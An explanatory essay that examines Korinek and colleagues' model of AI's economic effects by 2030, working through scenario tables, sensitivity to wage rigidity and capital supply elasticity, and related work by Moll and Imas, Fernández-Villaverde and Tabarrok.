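All three scenarios start from the same position in mid-2026, when AI affects 14 percent of tasks and people use it in 10 percent of the instances of those tasks. The 14 percent comes from records of how people use Claude at work. The 10 percent is partly a guess. The researchers set it below the 18 percent of American firms that used AI in late 2025 because most of those firms used it on few tasks. The table gives the inputs for 2030 and the main results.

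| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances where people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity where people use AI | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.23 times |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Reinstatement ratio | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **GDP compared with no AI** | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
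| **GDP growth in the year to January 2030** | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Average wage compared with no AI** | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| **Labor share** | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| **Unemployment rate** | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how people will use it, and ran the answers through the model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expected it to at least halve the time.

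The model uses a single elasticity of substitution, 0.5, between all instances. This implies that a contract review done by AI is no better a substitute for one done by a person than for a haircut, which is hard to believe if the two reviews are equally good. The assumption matters less than it otherwise would because the researchers set the amount of AI use directly instead of letting firms choose it.

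### Unemployment or lower wages

The labor market has three frictions. First, cognitive workers who lose their jobs are much less effective at searching outside cognitive work. In normal times, their search there is 17 percent as effective as it is within cognitive work, a figure based on past occupational switching. In the extreme scenario, it is 4 percent as effective. Second, other employers take time to advertise new jobs. Third, cognitive wages fall slowly, with half of the gap between the wage employers pay and the wage that would employ everyone closing each year in all three scenarios.

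Korinek and colleagues tested the last friction by rerunning the extreme scenario.

| How fast cognitive wages adjust | Cognitive wage | Cognitive unemployment | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | −42.2% | 2.6% | +36.6% |
| Half the gap each year (main version) | −11.5% | 17.9% | +32.4% |
| A tenth of the gap each year | +2.8% | 24.0% | +29.2% |

Wage rigidity hardly matters for a GDP forecast, but it determines what happens to cognitive workers. If wages fall at once, nearly all of these workers keep a job, at a much lower wage. If wages hardly fall, almost a quarter of them are unemployed, and the rest earn slightly more than they would without AI. This parameter has no agreed value. Employers rarely cut the pay of current staff, which suggests slow adjustment, but the pay of new hires adjusts quickly.

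### The supply of capital

Machines do the automated work, so automation increases the demand for capital. If capital is scarce, its rental price rises, which reduces the gain in wages. For small changes,

$$\text{wage gain}\approx\text{share of work done with AI}\times\text{gain per task}-\tfrac{2}{3}\times\text{rise in the rental price}$$

The two-thirds is capital's 40 percent share of income divided by labor's 60 percent share. In the substantial scenario, the first term is 5.4 percent. A 4.6 percent higher rental price subtracts about 3 percentage points from that, so workers get less than half of the gain.

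The capital supply elasticity (epsilon) governs how far the rental price rises. Korinek and colleagues set it to 3 and also tried other values.

| Epsilon | GDP, substantial | Average wage, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3 | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6 | +9.1% | +3.7% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

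In both scenarios, a low enough elasticity turns the average wage gain into a loss.

### Changing the other inputs

The paper reports no such runs for sigma, and it varies rho only together with other inputs. However, it gives an exact solution for the economy at full employment, called Proposition 1, which makes the calculation simple. Leave out AI's effect on research and let q be the share of work done with AI, ψ the automation share and a the logarithm of the productivity gain. Let R, W, Y and K be the rental price, wage, output and capital stock relative to an economy without AI, and let G stand for $e^{-(1-\sigma)a}$. Then

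$$s_L=1-\left[0.4+0.6\,\psi q\,(G-\rho)\right]R^{1-\sigma}$$

$$Z=1-q\left[1-\rho\psi-(1-\psi)G\right]$$

$$W=\left(\frac{s_L}{0.6\,Z}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)},\qquad Y=\frac{0.6\,W}{s_L},\qquad K=\frac{(1-s_L)\,Y}{0.4\,R}=R^{\varepsilon}$$

Here s_L is the labor share, and Z is the work left for people, counting work done with AI's help at its lower cost. The last equation determines R by setting the capital that firms want equal to the capital available.

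In the extreme scenario, q is 0.30, ψ is 0.9 and G is 0.67. The capital market balances when the rental price is 18.7 percent higher. The labor share is then 1 − 0.509 × 1.089 = 0.446, and Z is 0.72. The wage is (0.446 ÷ 0.432)² = 1.065 times its no-AI level, and output is 0.6 × 1.065 ÷ 0.446 = 1.43 times its no-AI level.

The next table repeats this calculation with one input changed in each row. These are new calculations, not results that Korinek and colleagues published. The last column gives the cost of an automated task as a percentage of what a worker would cost at the new wage. Firms prefer the machine when this figure is below 100, and it stays below 100 in every row.

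| Change to the extreme scenario | Output | Average wage | Labor share | Machine's cost relative to a worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (sigma 0.5, rho 0, epsilon 3) | +43% | +7% | 45% | 50% |
| Sigma 0.3 | +42% | +5% | 45% | 51% |
| Sigma 0.9 | +48% | +9% | 44% | 50% |
| Rho 0.5 | +26% | +16% | 55% | 42% |
| Automation share 50%, not 90% | +33% | +13% | 51% | 45% |
| Productivity gain 1.57 times, not 2.23 | +35% | −4% | 42% | 79% |
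| 12% of work done with AI, not 30% | +14% | +3% | 54% | 47% |
| Epsilon 1 | +29% | −14% | 40% | 73% |
| Unlimited capital | +58% | +29% | 49% | 35% |

Output is 43 percent higher in the first row and 32 percent higher in the published scenario. The first row is higher because its calculation lets everyone move to the best available job at once. In the published run where wages adjust at once but people still change occupations slowly, output is 37 percent higher. So more than half of the difference comes from people staying in the wrong occupation, and the rest comes from unemployment. To reach 43 percent, about 23 percent of cognitive workers would have to move to other work.

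The amount of work done with AI has the largest effect on output in the table, which supports Cunningham's view that much of the disagreement about growth is about AI. But wages depend more on the rest of the economy. With the same AI, the average wage could fall by 14 percent or rise by 29 percent.

The wage gain in the main version is also fragile. In this calculation, the average wage rises only if epsilon is above about 2.1, not far below the researchers' value of 3. Their approximate formula gives a threshold of about 1, but it is inaccurate for changes this large.

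The row with the smaller productivity gain illustrates what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation. When a machine takes over a task, the whole payment for that task moves from labor to capital, however little the machine saves. If the saving is small, the extra income it creates can't make up for the work people lose. Output still rises by 35 percent, mostly because the economy has much more capital.

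### Why sigma matters so little here

Changing sigma from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the output gain by only 6 points because AI in the extreme scenario makes work only 2.23 times as productive. The earlier calculations, in which free cognitive work added 19 percent to GDP at a sigma of 0.3 and about 3,700 percent at 0.9, treated that work as infinitely productive. The next table applies Proposition 1 to larger productivity gains and keeps everything else in the scenario the same.

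| Productivity where people use AI | Output, sigma 0.3 | Output, sigma 0.5 | Output, sigma 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 times | +42% | +43% | +48% |
| 10 times | +54% | +67% | +118% |
| Unlimited | +61% | +91% | over 2,000% |

At a sigma of 0.5, the automated tasks' share of spending falls from 16 percent to 12 percent in the extreme scenario. Most of the original share remains, so it makes little difference whether it shrinks slightly faster or slower.

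A forecaster looking four years ahead can therefore leave sigma at 0.5 without much risk, even though economists disagree about its value. The same assumption is risky in a forecast for 2045, because by then AI may do some tasks hundreds of times more cheaply than people. The result also depends on how much work AI does being set in advance, so that a bottleneck can't slow the spread of AI or attract extra research.

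### New tasks that lower output

If one new task appeared for every two automated, workers would gain more than twice as much, but output would rise by 26 percent instead of 43. Output would rise less because people would do some of the work that machines would otherwise have done, so firms would need fewer machines. The capital stock would end up 29 percent larger than without AI, instead of 67 percent.

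The model includes the loss from using fewer machines but leaves out the reasons anyone would create a new task, so I wouldn't conclude from it that new tasks are bad for growth. It assumes that people are as productive at a new task as at their old ones, and that the new task adds no variety or quality to what the economy produces. If people were about three times as productive at the new tasks, output would again be 43 percent higher, and the average wage would be 30 percent higher. Threefold is a large difference, but new kinds of work have included flying planes and writing software as well as doing nails.

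The effect on wages is more believable because it doesn't require new tasks to be especially valuable, though they must keep appearing when machines can do most cognitive work.

### Where the capital would come from

Epsilon is harder to defend than sigma. Its value is based on *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021), which models households that hold more wealth when the return is higher. That paper's result corresponds to an epsilon of about 6, but the economy in its model takes decades to settle. Korinek and colleagues halved this to 3, which they concede is still higher than five years of ordinary saving would imply. They argue that automated cognitive work mostly needs computing equipment, which companies can build within a year or two using money from around the world.

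In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. Given the model's ratio of capital to output (3.5) and its depreciation rate (5 percent a year), the United States would have to invest roughly three-quarters of its GDP every year from mid-2026 to the end of 2029, compared with 24 percent without AI. If Americans paid for all of this investment, only about a fifth of GDP would be left for consumption. Foreign investors could pay for part of it, but they would also want to build data centers at home. Computing equipment could also become much cheaper relative to other goods, which a model with one kind of capital can't represent.

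At the other extreme, suppose the capital stock can't respond to AI at all. Machines then become so expensive that firms leave about three-tenths of the automatable work to people. Output rises by only 5 percent, compared with 58 percent if capital were unlimited, and the average wage falls by 29 percent.

Saving can also determine the outcome in a second model, from Fernández-Villaverde's *Saving for the Machines* (2026), which studies how households pay for automation. According to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026), annual growth in one simulation reaches 11.7 percent when households choose how much to save. With the same technology but saving fixed at 23 percent, the model's figure for the United States in 2025, growth is 2.2 percent.

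Saving rises mainly because automation gives capital a larger share of income. Neither simulation is realistic by itself, because one fixes the saving rate and so ignores the higher return people would get by saving more, while the other assumes that households respond optimally to a change nobody has experienced. Actual saving would probably lie between the two. The 9.5-point gap shows how much depends on the saving rate, which many growth models take from past data without comment.

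In Fernández-Villaverde's model, the real yield on ten-year bonds jumps from 5.1 to 13.6 percent when automation arrives. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the return on capital rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save now unless the return is very high. In a common textbook model, each extra point of consumption growth requires an extra point of return. Korinek and colleagues leave out this link between growth and returns, and acknowledge that including it could raise the return on capital substantially. Their extreme scenario therefore probably has more capital than people would fund at its interest rate, and its GDP gain is probably too high for the AI it assumes.

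EconoTimes reports that, in the benchmark calculation, households that can't save suffer a loss equivalent to between two-fifths and two-thirds of their consumption. Keeping their consumption on trend for a time would cost up to a fifth of GDP. Taxing savers to pay for this could reduce the investment that the fast growth depends on, so the growth forecast and the cost of support aren't independent.

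Automation could reduce saving. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2017) models an economy in which smart machines gradually "undermine their customer base" by taking away people's income. Young workers who earn less save less, so the capital stock shrinks and the economy can end up poorer. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) studies when income from machines provides enough saving to pay for further automation after workers' saving has declined. That depends on who owns the machines and what the owners do with the income. An owner who reinvests everything can keep automation going even if workers save nothing.

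More saving doesn't necessarily help workers either. In the runs above, additional capital always raises wages because the amount of automation is fixed in advance. Acemoglu has studied a model in which firms choose how much to automate. In that model, a higher saving rate makes machines cheaper, so firms automate more, and wages fall at first and later grow more slowly. The large wage gain from unlimited capital in the table therefore depends on assuming that cheaper capital doesn't lead firms to automate more.

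### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth. Ben Moll is the economist behind the capital supply estimate above. He and Imas expect AI to become extremely capable, but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They argue that growth in double digits requires five things to be true together:

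1. Automation is fast and happens across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what gets automated.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The extreme scenario reaches 15.4 percent growth, so we can use it to test whether all five are needed. Automation does have to be fast. The share of work done with AI rises from 1.4 to 30 percent in three and a half years, and if the same GDP gain took until 2040, growth would average about 4 percent a year. But automation doesn't have to cover the whole economy, because the scenario reaches this growth without automating physical work.

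The second condition barely matters over this horizon, for the same reason that sigma doesn't. But the objection behind it is broader, because Moll and Imas include messy jobs and scarce physical inputs, which could keep firms from using AI on 60 percent of the work it can do. In this model, that would lower the rate of use, which has a large effect on output, but wouldn't change sigma.

The third condition looks like the weakest part of the scenario. The model assumes that firms sell whatever they produce, and the scenario requires investment at three times its normal share of GDP. The equations don't include the fourth condition. Cyberattacks would have to eliminate about 5 percent of the final year's output to bring that year's growth below 10 percent, far more than a few expensive thefts would.

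The scenario fails the fifth condition, since AI adds hardly anything to the stock of ideas by 2030, but it still produces double-digit growth. So Moll and Imas are too strict if growth only has to pass 10 percent in a single year. They have a stronger case if that growth has to continue. They point out that growth of 16.6 percent a year makes a country ten times as rich in 15 years. The scenario's figure of 15.4 is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to 16.6 as an ordinary percentage. But if AI did all cognitive work with the same productivity gain, output would be only 2.35 times its no-AI level under Proposition 1. Further growth would depend on robots, better AI or new ideas.

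Moll and Imas have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. Growth in the extreme scenario is just fast enough to put that bet at risk. They would still win if growth reached 11 or 12 percent, even though that would prove their argument wrong.

### What the model cannot vary

Robotics is the most important missing input, because the model relies on physical work to absorb displaced office workers. In the extreme scenario, wages outside cognitive occupations rise sharply because labor there becomes scarce. Robots that could do the same work would raise output further, but they would remove much of this wage increase and leave displaced workers fewer jobs to move into. AI can affect at most 62.4 percent of tasks in the model, whatever values a user enters.

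In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) ran the model's code for ten years instead of stopping in 2030. He found that workers as a whole would need a net transfer only in the modest scenario. Even in 2030, total labor income in the extreme scenario is about the same as without AI, because workers get a smaller share of a larger economy. He adds that a retiring accountant doesn't have to become a nurse, since a young person can choose nursing from the start. This is a good argument about adjustment over ten years, but his longer run still assumes that robots don't improve quickly, which Korinek and colleagues were unwilling to assume beyond 2030.

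In the model, research affects the economy but doesn't improve AI. Korinek and colleagues treat any gains from AI improving itself as already included in the productivity gain per task. A user can choose a larger gain, but it won't depend on chips, investment or research staff. If investment in computing slumped, AI in the model would keep improving on schedule. In reality, the shortage of capital that raised the rental price would probably slow AI progress too.

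The model also assumes that demand can't collapse. The essay *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes how it might. If most people have no money to buy what machines produce, and the owners of the machines already have all they want, firms reduce production and investment, and output can fall even though the economy could produce more. The published extreme scenario isn't close to this, since total labor income holds steady. With epsilon at 1, though, labor income falls by about 17 percent, and a model that allowed for weak demand could show a much smaller gain in GDP than the published 21 percent.

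The model also leaves out any government response. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring the income of cognitive occupations in the extreme scenario would take about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent better off. Tabarrok thinks they are too pessimistic about whether a government could do this, and notes that US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020. Part of the compensation could come from shifting taxes from wages to consumption. Neither calculation includes the effect of the taxes on saving, or how voters would affect the spread of AI if the compensation didn't arrive.
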